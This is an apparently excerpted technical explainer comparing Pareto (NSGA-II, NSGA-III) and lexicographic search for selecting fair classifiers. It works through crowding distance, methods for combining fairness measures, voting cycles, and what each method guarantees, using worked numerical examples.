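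Sorting takes most of the algorithm's own computing time. To speed it up, Deb and colleagues store two things for each candidate: how many others dominate it, and a list of those it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm then goes through their lists and subtracts one from the count of each candidate it finds there, and those that reach zero form the second front. For N candidates and M objectives, the work is on the order of M × N². The obvious method compares every candidate with every other on all objectives to find the first front, then starts again for the next one. It uses less memory, but in the worst case, where every front holds a single candidate, its work grows in proportion to M × N³.

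Fast nondominated sorting tends to run slower than the obvious method except in extreme cases, such as N candidates in N fronts, according to *Class FastNondominatedSorting* in the documentation of MOEA Framework, an open-source optimization library. The difference hardly matters for classifiers, because training them takes much longer than sorting them. A pool of 200 candidates contains 19,900 pairs, so comparing them all on five objectives requires about 100,000 comparisons of numbers, which take a tiny fraction of a second. Scoring 100 new candidates by three-fold cross-validation, as LGAFFS does, requires training 300 random forests.

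### Crowding distance

To compute the crowding distance, NSGA-II sorts the candidates in a front by one objective at a time. For each candidate i it measures the gap between the two neighbors, one on either side, and divides it by the range of that objective within the front:

Crowding distance(i) = Σₘ (fₘ(next above i) − fₘ(next below i)) / (highest fₘ − lowest fₘ)

Each candidate's distance is a sum over the objectives. The candidates with the highest and lowest score on any objective get an infinite distance, so NSGA-II keeps them as long as there is room.

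To apply this to the five example models, take accuracy as one objective and the mean of the three fairness scores as the other.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean fairness | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.800 | 0.767 | 1 | infinite |
| M2 | 0.792 | 0.798 | 1 | 0.53 |
| M3 | 0.784 | 0.843 | 1 | 1.77 |
| M4 | 0.700 | 0.973 | 1 | infinite |
| M5 | 0.791 | 0.780 | 2 | – |

M2 dominates M5, which therefore falls into the second front. In the first front, accuracy ranges over 0.100 and mean fairness over 0.207. M2's neighbors are M1 and M3:

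M2: (0.800 − 0.784) / 0.100 + (0.843 − 0.767) / 0.207 = 0.16 + 0.37 = 0.53

M3's neighbors are M2 and M4, and M4 is far away:

M3: (0.792 − 0.700) / 0.100 + (0.973 − 0.798) / 0.207 = 0.92 + 0.85 = 1.77

If the next population has three places, NSGA-II keeps M1, M4 and M3 and drops M2. M2 adds little to the range of trade-offs, since M1 and M3 lie close to it on either side. Lexicographic search with ε = 0.01 would choose M2 from the same models, because it is the fairest one within a point of the best accuracy. That choice suits a bank that will give up at most one point of accuracy, since M3 and M4 lose more than that.

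A larger population would have room for M2, but its models would still be spread in the same way. If 100 models were spread evenly over the ten points of accuracy between M4 and M1, only about ten would lie within one point of the highest accuracy. Most of the search effort would go into models that this bank would never use, which is Brookhouse and Freitas's objection to Pareto search.

Deb and colleagues also gave NSGA-II a way to handle constraints, which is a partial remedy. A candidate that meets every constraint ranks above any candidate that violates one. If two candidates both violate constraints, the one with the smaller violation ranks higher. Ordinary dominance applies only among candidates that meet every constraint. Suppose the bank requires an accuracy of at least 0.790. M1 and M2 then form the first front and M5 the second, followed by M3, which misses the limit by 0.006, and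 finally M4. The three places go to M1, M2 and M5. However, the bank must know the limit before the search starts, whereas a lexicographic tolerance adapts to whatever accuracy is achievable.

### What gets lost in the cut

NSGA-II computes the crowding distances once, then removes as many candidates as it needs to without updating the distances of the rest. In the example, M3's distance should rise from 1.77 to 2.00 after M2 is removed. This flaw does no harm there, but it can when NSGA-II removes many candidates at once. If the models in a front are evenly spaced, nearly all of them have the same distance, so NSGA-II chooses which to remove at random and may remove several neighboring models.

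In *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, Zheng and Doerr (2022) measured the effect on OneMinMax, a test problem in which one objective counts the zeros in a bit string and the other counts the ones. Every string is on the Pareto front, so only the spread matters. With strings of 601 bits and a population of 151, gaps of about 15 points regularly appeared in the front, where an even spread would leave gaps of 5. When the algorithm updated the distances after each removal, as Saku Kukkonen and Deb had proposed in 2006, the largest gap was 5 or 6. The update takes little extra computation, so a developer who wants a reliable picture of the front has good reason to use it.

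Two feature subsets can have exactly the same scores. The 2002 paper does not discuss such duplicates. MOEA Framework gives them a crowding distance of zero, so it discards the copies first.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025), which uses NSGA-II to set car insurance premiums, describes the algorithm as "ensuring monotonic improvement" toward the true Pareto front. The best score on each objective never gets worse, but the front between the extremes can get worse. In the example, once NSGA-II has dropped M2, none of the remaining models (M1, M3 and M4) dominates M5. If a later generation produces a child with M5's scores, that child enters the first front, even though the dropped M2 was better on both objectives.

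### Dominance weakens as objectives are added

Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two other algorithms on nine test problems with two objectives each. NSGA-II spread its solutions better on all nine and came closer to the true Pareto front on seven. Fairness problems often have more objectives, and dominance then rules out a smaller share of the candidates.

For two random candidates compared on M independent objectives with no ties, the chance that one is better on every objective is 2 / 2ᴹ. That is one in two for two objectives and one in sixteen for five.

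The number of non-dominated candidates follows from a recurrence. Let E(n, M) be the expected number among n random candidates. With one objective, only the best candidate is non-dominated, so E(n, 1) = 1. With more objectives, sort the candidates by the last one, best first. The candidate in position k is worse than the k − 1 before it on that objective and better than all those after it, so only those before it can dominate it. It survives if it is non-dominated among the first k on the other M − 1 objectives. Each of those k candidates is equally likely to survive that test, so the probability is E(k, M − 1) / k. Adding these up gives

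E(n, M) = E(1, M − 1) / 1 + E(2, M − 1) / 2 + … + E(n, M − 1) / n

For two candidates and two objectives the formula gives 1 + ½ = 1.5. This is correct, because half the time one candidate dominates the other and half the time both survive. For 100 candidates it gives these figures:

| Objectives | Expected number non-dominated, out of 100 | Chance that one of two candidates dominates the other |
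|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 1 in 16 |

The two-objective figure is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 5.19. The three-objective figure is 14.27, which is half the sum of the square of the two-objective figure (26.91) and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100² (1.63). *Maxima in hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and Hwang, 2005) traces the history of a well-known approximation for large n, (ln n)^(M−1) / (M − 1)!. At n = 100 this approximation is much too low for several objectives, giving only 19 for five.

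Real fairness scores are not independent. Fewer candidates are non-dominated than the table suggests if two scores tend to rise and fall together, and more are if the scores conflict. In OneMinMax, where the objectives are exact opposites, every candidate is non-dominated.

The table also describes only the random starting population. Robin Purshouse and Peter Fleming observed in experiments with NSGA-II that the share of non-dominated candidates rises quickly toward 100 percent as the search removes dominated ones. The sorting step then puts almost every candidate in the first front, so survival depends on the crowding distance, which favors isolated candidates regardless of their quality.

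Crowding distance itself becomes misleading with three or more objectives, according to Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*. With two objectives, a candidate's neighbors on accuracy are also its neighbors on fairness, in reverse order, because on a front a gain on one always means a loss on the other. With more, the neighbors on each objective can be different candidates that are far away on everything else. Zheng and Doerr give an example with four objectives and five candidates:

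| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 | 99 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Objective 2 | 101 | 99 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Objective 3 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
| Objective 4 | 200 | 200 | 101 | 99 | 100 |

A and B lie close together, as do C and D, and E is on its own. On every objective, E's score of 100 lies between a 99 and a 101, so its crowding distance is only 4 × 2/101, or about 0.08. All the others have a distance of about 2 or more, so NSGA-II would drop E first even though it is the most isolated candidate. Zheng and Doerr prove that, on an extended version of OneMinMax, this flaw prevents the algorithm from covering the front in any reasonable time.

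The flaw also affects the running example if NSGA-II treats demographic parity, false-positive balance and false-negative balance as separate objectives instead of averaging them. M2 then has the lowest, and therefore worst, false-negative balance of the four models, 0.795, so it gets an infinite distance and is kept. M3, which is not the best or worst on anything, has a distance of 3.49 and is removed. With two objectives, a model cannot be kept just for being the worst on one, because the worst model on one objective is always the best on the other.

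### Reference points in NSGA-III

*An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm* (Deb and Jain, 2014) presents NSGA-III, which is designed for problems with four or more objectives. Like NSGA-II, it merges parents and children and sorts them into fronts. When a front is too big for the remaining places, it uses a fixed set of directions instead of the crowding distance to select which solutions survive.

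NSGA-III first converts each score into a shortfall from the best score found on that objective, and rescales the shortfalls to a similar range. It then lays a regular grid of reference points over the possible mixes of shortfalls and draws a line through each one from the ideal point, where every shortfall is zero. It assigns each candidate to the reference point whose line is nearest. To fill the remaining places, it repeatedly picks the reference point with the fewest survivors. If that point has no survivors yet, it selects the candidate closest to the point's line; otherwise, it selects one of the point's remaining candidates at random. A reference point with no candidates in the front is excluded for that generation.

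With accuracy and mean fairness as the objectives, the simplest grid with a point between the extremes has three points, which put the shortfall all in fairness, half in each objective, and all in accuracy. M1 has no shortfall in accuracy and the largest in fairness, so it lies on the line for the first point. M4 lies on the line for the third. M2's rescaled shortfalls are 0.08 in accuracy and 0.85 in fairness, and M3's are 0.16 and 0.63. Both are closer to the first line than to the middle one, so no model belongs to the middle point. M1 and M4 each take a place, and the third place goes to M2 or M3 at random.

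NSGA-III therefore spreads the population more steadily when dominance separates few candidates, but it doesn't make dominance a stricter filter or favor M2 much more than NSGA-II did. Deb and Jain tested it on artificial problems with 3 to 15 objectives and got satisfactory results on all of them, although a rival method, MOEA/D, did better on one family.

The number of reference points grows quickly. With M objectives and p divisions along each axis, it is

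H = (M + p − 1)! / (p! × (M − 1)!)

With five objectives and six divisions, the grid has 210 points, and Deb and Jain recommend a population of about the same size as the grid. With fewer than five divisions, every point lies on the edge of the grid, with a shortfall of zero on at least one objective. Five divisions give 126 points, and only one of them has a shortfall on all five objectives. For large numbers of objectives, Deb and Jain use fewer points by combining two smaller grids, one inside the other.

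Users can also choose the reference points. A bank that cares mostly about accuracy could place them all where the shortfall in accuracy is small, and the search would concentrate on models such as M1, M2 and M3. This brings a preference back into the search, but as a region of interest rather than a strict ranking.

### Pareto search applied to fair classifiers

Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas (2021), in *How fair can we go in machine learning?*, were among the first to use NSGA-II for fairness. They knew of no earlier work that applied multi-objective optimization to the field. They ran NSGA-II with one objective for accuracy and one for fairness, on five datasets common in fairness research. Each candidate was a list of five settings for a logistic regression or a decision tree. For trees, these were the splitting criterion, the maximum depth, the minimum number of records needed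 to split a node, the maximum number of leaves and the weight of the positive class. The class weight matters for fairness because it shifts errors between false positives and false negatives.

Valdivia and colleagues first grew a tree with default settings and used its depth and number of leaves as upper limits for all the others. They trained each candidate on one part of the training data, scored it on another part, and tested the final front on separate data. They concluded that the classifiers could become fairer with a small loss of accuracy. Their search had two objectives, and with so few, dominance still rules out many candidates and a user can see the whole front on one chart.

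A genetic algorithm for fair feature selection soon followed, also using NSGA-II with two objectives. It scored feature subsets by statistical disparity, the gap in acceptance rates between groups, and by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the positive predictive value. Brookhouse and Freitas later modified this algorithm to build PGAFFS, the Pareto method they compared with LGAFFS. They wrote that by 2023 nearly all genetic algorithms for fair classification used the Pareto approach.

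More recent studies keep the algorithm but change what it searches over or optimizes. In *Multi-Objective Approach to Balance Fairness and Accuracy*, Irfan, Loughran and colleagues (2025) evolve causal graphs, diagrams of which variables influence which, with fairness and accuracy as the objectives. They report better fairness with competitive accuracy, and the graphs also help to show where bias may enter the data. *GESD* (2026) optimizes demographic parity, AUC and a third objective, the gap between groups in how the model's decisions are explained. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Any other outcome-based fairness measure could replace demographic parity.

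*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* applies NSGA-II to premiums, which are amounts of money rather than yes-or-no decisions. It tests generalized linear models and XGBoost (a method that adds up many small decision trees) on two motor insurance datasets. It also checks for adverse selection separately for men and women. Adverse selection occurs when customers who pay too much for their risk leave for a cheaper insurer and those who pay too little stay. Most fairness scores don't measure this, so an insurer could choose the fairest model on a front and then lose the customers whose premiums helped cover the others' claims. The study argues that a Pareto search suits cases like this because it requires no preferences in advance and the shape of the front is usually unknown.

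*A data-science pipeline to enable the Interpretability of Many-Objective Feature Selection* (Njoku, Abelló and colleagues, 2023) uses NSGA-III to choose feature subsets by six objectives: size, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), F1 score, overlap between the chosen features, statistical parity and equalized odds, which compares error rates across groups.

| | Hospital readmission of diabetes patients | German credit risk |
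|---|---|---|
| Records | 101,766 | 1,000 |
| Features | 57 | 21 |
| Classifier | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
| Sensitive feature | Gender | Sex |
| Population size | 58 | 22 |
| Non-dominated models returned | 52 | 19 |
| Features per model | 7 to 19 | 1 to 10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.505 to 0.542 | 0.500 to 0.661 |
| Statistical parity | 0.843 to 0.925 | 0.749 to 1 |
| Equalized odds | 0.713 to 0.840 | 0.212 to 0.800 |

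In the final populations, 90 percent of candidates were non-dominated for diabetes and 86 percent for credit. By the recurrence above, about 39 of 58 random candidates, or 68 percent, would be non-dominated with six independent objectives. The populations were also very small for NSGA-III. With six objectives, a single grid needs at least 462 reference points for any of them to have a shortfall on every objective.

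A more basic problem with the diabetes front is that its 52 models can hardly predict readmission. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.542, while a classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5. The models' fairness scores of 0.84 to 0.92 on statistical parity are therefore weak evidence of what a useful classifier could achieve.

In a shorter version of the paper from 2024, Njoku and colleagues compared the 19 models for the credit data in a table to choose the best one. One model was best, or tied for best, on four of the six objectives, but they rejected it because it used only one feature, the length of the applicant's employment, which is too little to build a model on. Two of those four objectives were subset size and overlap between features, on which a model with one feature automatically scores best.

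To replace this kind of inspection, the 2023 version proposes a procedure for choosing a model from the front. It groups similar models, weights the objectives, ranks the models and then looks at which features the models use most often and how much each feature contributes to the predictions. The ranking uses TOPSIS, a standard decision method that prefers models close to the best value found on each objective and far from the worst. If S⁺ is a model's weighted distance from the best values and S⁻ its weighted distance from the worst, its score is

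S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻)

Users who know which objectives matter most can order them. Njoku and colleagues instead calculated each objective's weight from the results, dividing its range across the front by its standard deviation. For the diabetes data, this put subset size first, with a weight of 0.197, and equalized odds last. The top-ranked model had ten features. The order came from how the 52 models happened to be scattered, not from a decision that a short list of features mattered more than equal error rates for men and women. Another run of the search could have produced a different order.

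## How can several fairness criteria be combined?

Lexicographic and Pareto search both need a rule for handling several fairness measures. The five main options are to rank the measures, treat each as a separate Pareto objective, average them, use only the worst one, or hold a vote over every possible ranking, as LGAFFS does.

Two invented models with the same accuracy illustrate how much the rule for combining fairness criteria matters. X scores 0.92 on demographic parity, consistency and false-positive balance, but 0.60 on false-negative balance. Y scores 0.90 on all four. If a bank used X, the 0.60 could mean that it rejects 10 percent of the good payers in one group and 50 percent in the other.

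| Rule | What it assumes | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full priority list | Someone can rank the fairness measures | Y if false-negative balance comes first, otherwise X |
| Separate Pareto objectives | Nothing about importance | Keeps both |
| Arithmetic mean | A point on one measure is worth a point on any other | Y, by 0.90 to 0.84 |
| Worst measure | A low score is equally bad on every measure | Y, by 0.90 to 0.60 |
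| Vote over all 24 orders | Measures count equally, and the size of a lead does not matter | X, by 18 to 6 |

### What each rule assumes

A full priority list suits a user who has a reason to care most about one measure, such as a lender who mainly wants to avoid turning away good payers. The first measure on the list decides nearly every comparison. Brookhouse and Freitas thought it would be "unfair" to put one of the four measures ahead of the rest.

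Using separate Pareto objectives avoids that judgment, but with five objectives dominance rules out few candidates, and the user still has to choose between X and Y at the end.

PGAFFS, the Pareto method that Brookhouse and Freitas compared with LGAFFS, has two objectives: accuracy and the arithmetic mean of the four fairness scores. It uses NSGA-II, which requires a score for each candidate, so it could not reuse the LGAFFS vote, which only picks a winner between two. The two algorithms therefore differ in how they combine fairness measures as well as in how they search, which complicates comparing them. The mean is a weighted sum with equal weights, so a candidate that is better on three of the four measures can still be dominated by one that is at least as accurate and has a higher mean. Equal weights also do not guarantee equal influence, since a measure that hardly varies between candidates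 barely affects how their means compare.

Judging models by their worst measure protects against a model like X, but it depends on the scores being comparable. Brookhouse and Freitas tested LGAFFS on ProPublica's data, with race as the sensitive feature, and compared it with a greedy method that adds one feature at a time and with using all the features. Consistency was between 0.66 and 0.68 for all three, and every other fairness score was at least 0.77, so a worst-measure rule would have compared the models on consistency alone. LGAFFS was 0.001 ahead of the full feature set on that measure, and the rule would have ignored its leads of 0.058 on demographic parity and 0.085 on false-positive balance.

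Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, describe the same difficulty for groups of people. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age, which had about ten times more potential to improve predictions for the non-white group. One standard method minimizes the largest shortfall from what each group could have had with its own best model. It captured 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers but made predictions for white workers worse than simply guessing the average. Han and colleagues instead measure the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves:

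Relative improvement = (baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss)

Maximizing the smaller of the two shares gave both groups 57 percent. When several models tie on the worst share, a refinement called leximin compares the second-worst, and so on. This is a lexicographic comparison in which each model's own results determine the order in which its shares are compared.

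Han and colleagues point out that the groups in their formula could also be evaluation metrics. Fairness scores would need a different baseline, because the one they suggest for classification, always predicting the majority class, already scores 1 on all four fairness measures. A classifier trained on every feature could serve instead, but wherever it is already close to the best achievable score, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable.

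### The vote is a simple majority

LGAFFS considers all 24 orders of the four measures. In each order, the first measure on which the two models differ by more than ε determines which model gets the vote. A shorter procedure gives the same result.

Suppose model A leads by more than ε on *a* of the measures, and model B on *b* of them. Measures on which they tie never decide anything. In any order, the deciding measure is whichever of the other *a* + *b* comes first. By symmetry, each of these comes first equally often, in 24 / (*a* + *b*) of the orders. So

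Votes for A = 24 × a / (a + b)

Votes for B = 24 × b / (a + b)

The candidate that leads on more measures wins. X leads Y on three measures and trails on one, so it wins by 18 votes to 6. The only other possible results are 24–0, 16–8, 12–12 and no votes for either. LGAFFS also requires the winner to lead by more than one vote, but the smallest possible lead is eight, so this never affects the result. A program could therefore count measures instead of going through the 24 orders.

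The size of a lead has no effect once it exceeds ε, so X would still win by 18 to 6 if its false-negative balance were 0.10.

This is a weakness when the large gap is real, but it helps when the gap is noise. On the Portuguese-language student data, the false-positive balance of the models picked from PGAFFS's fronts ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. One score was 0.4286, or 3/7, which suggests that one group had as few as seven negative cases in the test data. With seven cases, changing two predictions can move the score by 0.29. A swing like that changes the mean by a quarter as much, while in the vote it can affect only one measure out of four.

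### Majorities can go in circles

Lexicographic search can produce cycles because of its tolerance. The vote adds a second cause, which would remain even if ε were zero. Take three equally accurate models with the same consistency:

| Model | Demographic parity | False-positive balance | False-negative balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

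P leads Q on the first two measures, Q leads R on the first and third, and R leads P on the second and third. Each model beats one rival by 16 votes to 8 and loses to the other by the same margin. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century. Ranking the models by their mean avoids it, because numbers cannot be ranked in a cycle. All three models have the same mean, so they tie.

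A chain of majority wins can also lead to a much worse model. Start with Y and X, and add three more models that have the same accuracy:

| Model | Demographic parity | Consistency | False-positive balance | False-negative balance | Vote against the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | – |
| X | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.60 | Wins 18–6 |
| W | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.62 | Wins 18–6 |
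| V | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | Wins 18–6 |
| U | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Wins 18–6 |

Every model beats the one above it, but U is more than 0.2 worse than Y on every measure. Real feature subsets are unlikely to form such a regular sequence, and U would lose 24–0 to Y if Y were still in the population. But a tournament compares only two candidates at a time, and the rule itself does not prevent this kind of decline.

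LGAFFS's elitism is safer because it averages each candidate's rank over the 24 orders. P, Q and R each come first in eight orders, second in eight and third in eight, so all three have an average rank of 2, and LGAFFS copies the most accurate of them.

### Are four measures really four objectives?

If two fairness measures always rise and fall together, one of them is redundant. Brookhouse and Freitas calculated the correlation between each pair of measures for LGAFFS. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together in a perfect linear relationship, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means they move in opposite directions.

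| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and false-negative balance | 0.71 |
| Consistency and false-positive balance | −0.59 |
| Consistency and false-negative balance | 0.42 |
| Demographic parity and consistency | 0.24 |
| Demographic parity and false-positive balance | 0.08 |
| False-positive and false-negative balance | 0.02 |

None of the six correlations is close to 1, so no measure can fully replace another. Even at the strongest correlation, 0.71, one measure accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.71² = 0.50). But the four measures do overlap. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of measures that capture the most variation, and for these six correlations, two combinations together capture about 85 percent. This suggests that two or three fairness objectives would carry most of the information in the four.

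Overlap between measures also affects the vote. If demographic parity and false-negative balance always agreed, a model that led on both could never lose, because the other two measures could at most produce a 12–12 tie. Adding a near-copy of a measure also increases that measure's weight in the mean. An exact copy does not change Pareto dominance, the worst score or the result of a priority list.

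However, the correlations are a poor guide to which measures to drop. Recalculating the two largest from the published scores shows that they compare LGAFFS's final results across its 21 test problems, each of which pairs a dataset with one sensitive feature. They describe how scores differ from one dataset to another, whereas a search has to choose between models for the same dataset. The −0.59 comes mostly from the six problems based on the Portuguese-language student data, which combine high consistency with low false-positive balance. Without them, the correlation is only about −0.14. A developer who wants fewer objectives would do better to calculate correlations among the candidates in a trial search on their own data.

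### Lexicase selection

LGAFFS counts the votes from every order of its measures. An earlier method, from *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers* (La Cava and Moore, 2020), draws one order at random each time it needs a parent. It was designed to make classifiers fair to subgroups that combine several sensitive features, such as older black women. Five sensitive features with two values each define 242 groups, if a group can specify one or more of the features.

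La Cava and Moore used genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs or formulas, here ones that build new features for a classifier. They chose parents by adapting lexicase selection:

1. The algorithm starts with the whole population as a pool.
2. It draws a subgroup at random and checks how far each candidate's error rate for that subgroup is from its error rate for everyone. It keeps only the candidates that do best, or nearly best.
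3. It repeats this with other subgroups until one candidate remains. If the checks run out first, it picks one of the survivors at random.

Each parent goes through a new random sequence of checks. The checks all measure a gap in false positive or false negative rates and differ only in the subgroup. LGAFFS instead uses four different measures on a single pair of groups.

Random orders also give specialists a chance of being selected. With the four fairness measures as checks, lexicase selection would choose Y over X only when false-negative balance comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. LGAFFS would choose X every time. In a pool of P, Q and R, lexicase selection would make each a parent a third of the time. It therefore keeps a variety of models in the population, and cycles don't cause it problems.

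La Cava and Moore tested their fair version of lexicase selection on four datasets against ordinary lexicase selection, which uses individual training records as its checks, random search, and NSGA-II. NSGA-II's fairness objective was the average gap in error rates over groups defined by one sensitive feature at a time. The fair version of lexicase selection did not differ from the ordinary one, and random search did at least as well as the other methods. These results are weak support for checking subgroups in random order. On these datasets, the way the algorithm chose parents seems to have mattered less than its ability to generate many different models.

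La Cava's group has since turned to Pareto methods that work with existing learning algorithms. Its *FOMO* toolkit adds multi-objective optimization to ordinary machine-learning models, and a companion project applies it to combined subgroups. *APFEx* (2025) also treats fairness to combined subgroups as an explicit objective, but it searches for the Pareto front by following gradients instead of evolving a population.

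### Freitas's hybrid framework

The rules so far apply one principle to all the fairness measures. Freitas proposes dividing the objectives into groups and choosing between Pareto and lexicographic comparison twice, once for the objectives within each group and once for the groups themselves. Leaving out combinations that use the same method throughout, there are four scenarios:

1. Pareto across groups, lexicographic within every group.
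2. Pareto across groups, with lexicographic comparison in some groups and Pareto in others.
3. Lexicographic across groups, Pareto within every group.
4. Lexicographic across groups, with Pareto comparison in some groups and lexicographic in others.

His example for the first scenario is a cancer classifier. One group contains recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value), with recall first because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. The other group contains two measures of how easy the model is to interpret. One model dominates another if it wins the lexicographic comparison in at least one group and loses in none. Because each group yields a single result, dominance ranks more pairs of models than it would with four separate objectives.

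The third scenario is the closest to the problem of combining accuracy with several fairness measures. Freitas illustrates it with a classifier that predicts which employees should be promoted. The first group contains two accuracy measures, AUROC (another name for AUC) and AUPRC, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall over all possible cutoffs. The second group contains two fairness measures, the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and in true negative rate. Smaller gaps are better.

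| Measure | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| AUPRC | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gap in true negative rate | 0.25 | 0.30 |

C1 has the better AUROC and C2 the better AUPRC, so neither dominates on accuracy and the first group is a tie. C1 is better on both fairness measures, so it dominates on fairness and wins. The comparison needs no tolerance threshold because it depends only on whether one classifier dominates the other in each group, not on how much their scores differ.

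Even without a threshold, tiny differences can change the result. If C2's AUROC were 0.73, it would dominate on accuracy and win, however unfair it was, but at 0.729 it loses. A large difference can also fail to affect the accuracy comparison. If C1 had an AUROC of 0.90 and an AUPRC of 0.600, and C2 had 0.70 and 0.601, they would still tie on accuracy, and the choice would depend on fairness.

With only one accuracy measure, as in LGAFFS, any difference counts as dominance, so the fairness group would almost never affect the choice. Splitting the geometric mean into sensitivity and specificity would give two measures, but a bank's classifier that rejects every applicant would then beat one that scores 0.80 on both. Its specificity is 1, so neither classifier dominates the other on accuracy, and it wins on fairness with four perfect scores. AUROC and AUPRC are safer because a classifier that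 gives everyone the same score does badly on both.

### Hybrids that exist

Freitas's paper sets out the framework and leaves building and testing it to future work. Researchers in engineering optimization had already built algorithms for two of its scenarios. *Solving Mixed Pareto-Lexicographic Multi-Objective Optimization Problems: The Case of Priority Chains* (Lai, Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2020) adapts NSGA-II to problems in which several ranked lists of objectives have equal priority, as in the first scenario. The sequel, *The Case of Priority Levels* (Lai, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2021), addresses groups of equally important objectives with a ranking between the groups, as in the third.

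The sequel also shows that the obvious pairwise rule for such groups, which is the one Freitas uses in the promotion example, can go in circles. The counterexample has three solutions with two objectives in each group, all to be minimized:

| Solution | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5 | 2, 2 |
| B | 4, 3 | 7, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 | 9, 8 |

A and B tie in the first group, and so do B and C. In the second group, A beats B and B beats C. But C dominates A in the first group, so each solution beats one of the others and loses to the other.

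To fix this, Lai and colleagues sort the whole population into Pareto fronts on the first group of objectives, then split each front by the second group, and so on. On the first group, B and C are in the first front because neither dominates the other, while C dominates A. B dominates C on the second group, so the final order is B, C, A. As with LGAFFS's shortlist, comparing candidates with the whole population prevents cycles, but the ranking of two solutions can then depend on which others are present.

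Lai and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm, PL-NSGA-II, on an artificial problem they had devised, with three primary and two secondary objectives. Over 50 runs, its solutions had an average error of 0.002 on the primary objectives, compared with 0.15 for ordinary NSGA-II with the priorities imposed only after the search. Lai and colleagues also tested the algorithm on the design of aircraft and of cars that protect passengers in a crash.

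*Balanced Adaptive Subspace Collaboration for Mixed Pareto-Lexicographic Multi-Objective Problems with Priority Levels* (Hong, 2025) reports that most earlier attempts to build priorities into the search used rules that can cycle. Hong also argues that following the priorities too strictly can make the search settle too early. Hong's remedy is to bring back thresholds, as margins that a lead must exceed and that shrink toward zero as the search ends. On 15 benchmark problems with four objectives, Hong's algorithm was significantly better than PL-NSGA-II on eight, worse on four and no different on three. The 63 test problems included 30 on scheduling semiconductor production but none on fairness. As of late 2026, no test of this kind of hybrid on fair classifiers appears to have been published.

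## What does each approach guarantee?

A comparison rule can guarantee something only about the models it compares. The simplest case is an ideal search that scores every possible model without error. Real searches score only a tiny share of the possible models on limited data, and both limits weaken the guarantees.

### A strict lexicographic winner is on the Pareto front

A model that wins under a strict lexicographic order is Pareto optimal. If some model B dominated the winner A, B would be better on the first objective in the priority list where the two differ, so the lexicographic order would rank B ahead of A.

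A model can be on the Pareto front without winning under any strict order of the objectives. Among the five example models, M1 wins if accuracy comes first, and M4 wins if any of the three fairness scores comes first. No order selects M2 or M3, although both are on the front. Four objectives have only 24 possible orders, so strict ranking can select at most 24 combinations of scores, while a front can hold thousands.

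For any model that is not on the complete Pareto front, some model on the front is at least as good on every objective. The front therefore contains a best model for every possible ranking of the objectives, so a user who had it could choose a ranking afterwards without ending up with a worse model.

### What a tolerance changes

This example has three new models. Accuracy is the first priority, demographic parity the second and false-positive balance the third, with a tolerance of ε = 0.01.

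| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity | False-positive balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| K | 0.795 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| L | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

All three tie on accuracy, and J drops out because it is far behind on demographic parity. K and L differ by only 0.005 on each fairness score, so they tie on those too, although L dominates K. The usual tie-breaker is accuracy, but K and L are equally accurate. A program may therefore return K, for example because it found K first. Such ties are most likely on small datasets, where accuracy can take few different values.

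A weaker guarantee holds if the search compares each model with the best one. Any model that dominates the final choice then scores at most ε higher on each objective. For each objective in turn, the search keeps the models within ε of the highest score among those that remain. Suppose the final choice is A, and B dominates A. B passes every cutoff that A passes, so B is never eliminated. A's score on each objective is within ε of the highest remaining score, so it is also within ε of B's.

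Cheng and Nguyen (2025), in *Green-LLM*, give a proportional version of this guarantee. They distribute requests to language models among data centers, with electricity cost, carbon emissions and delay as ranked objectives. Their method minimizes each objective in turn while keeping the earlier ones within a factor of 1 + ε of their lowest values. They later remark that no solution can improve an objective by more than a factor of 1 + ε without making a higher-priority one worse, which is more accurate than the claim in their introduction that the method guarantees Pareto-optimal solutions.

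The search can recover full Pareto optimality simply by applying the strict order to the models that pass every cutoff. This works because any model that dominates one of these also passes every cutoff, and the strict order never ranks a dominated model first. LexiFlow breaks ties this way, and the same step would choose L over K.

Pairwise comparison can make much worse choices because of its cycles. Suppose a program has compared M1, M2 and M3 in that order and kept M3. The next model has an accuracy of 0.795 and scores 0.60 on every fairness measure. It beats M3 because it is 0.011 more accurate, so the program returns it, even though M1 is more accurate and at least 0.10 better on every fairness measure.

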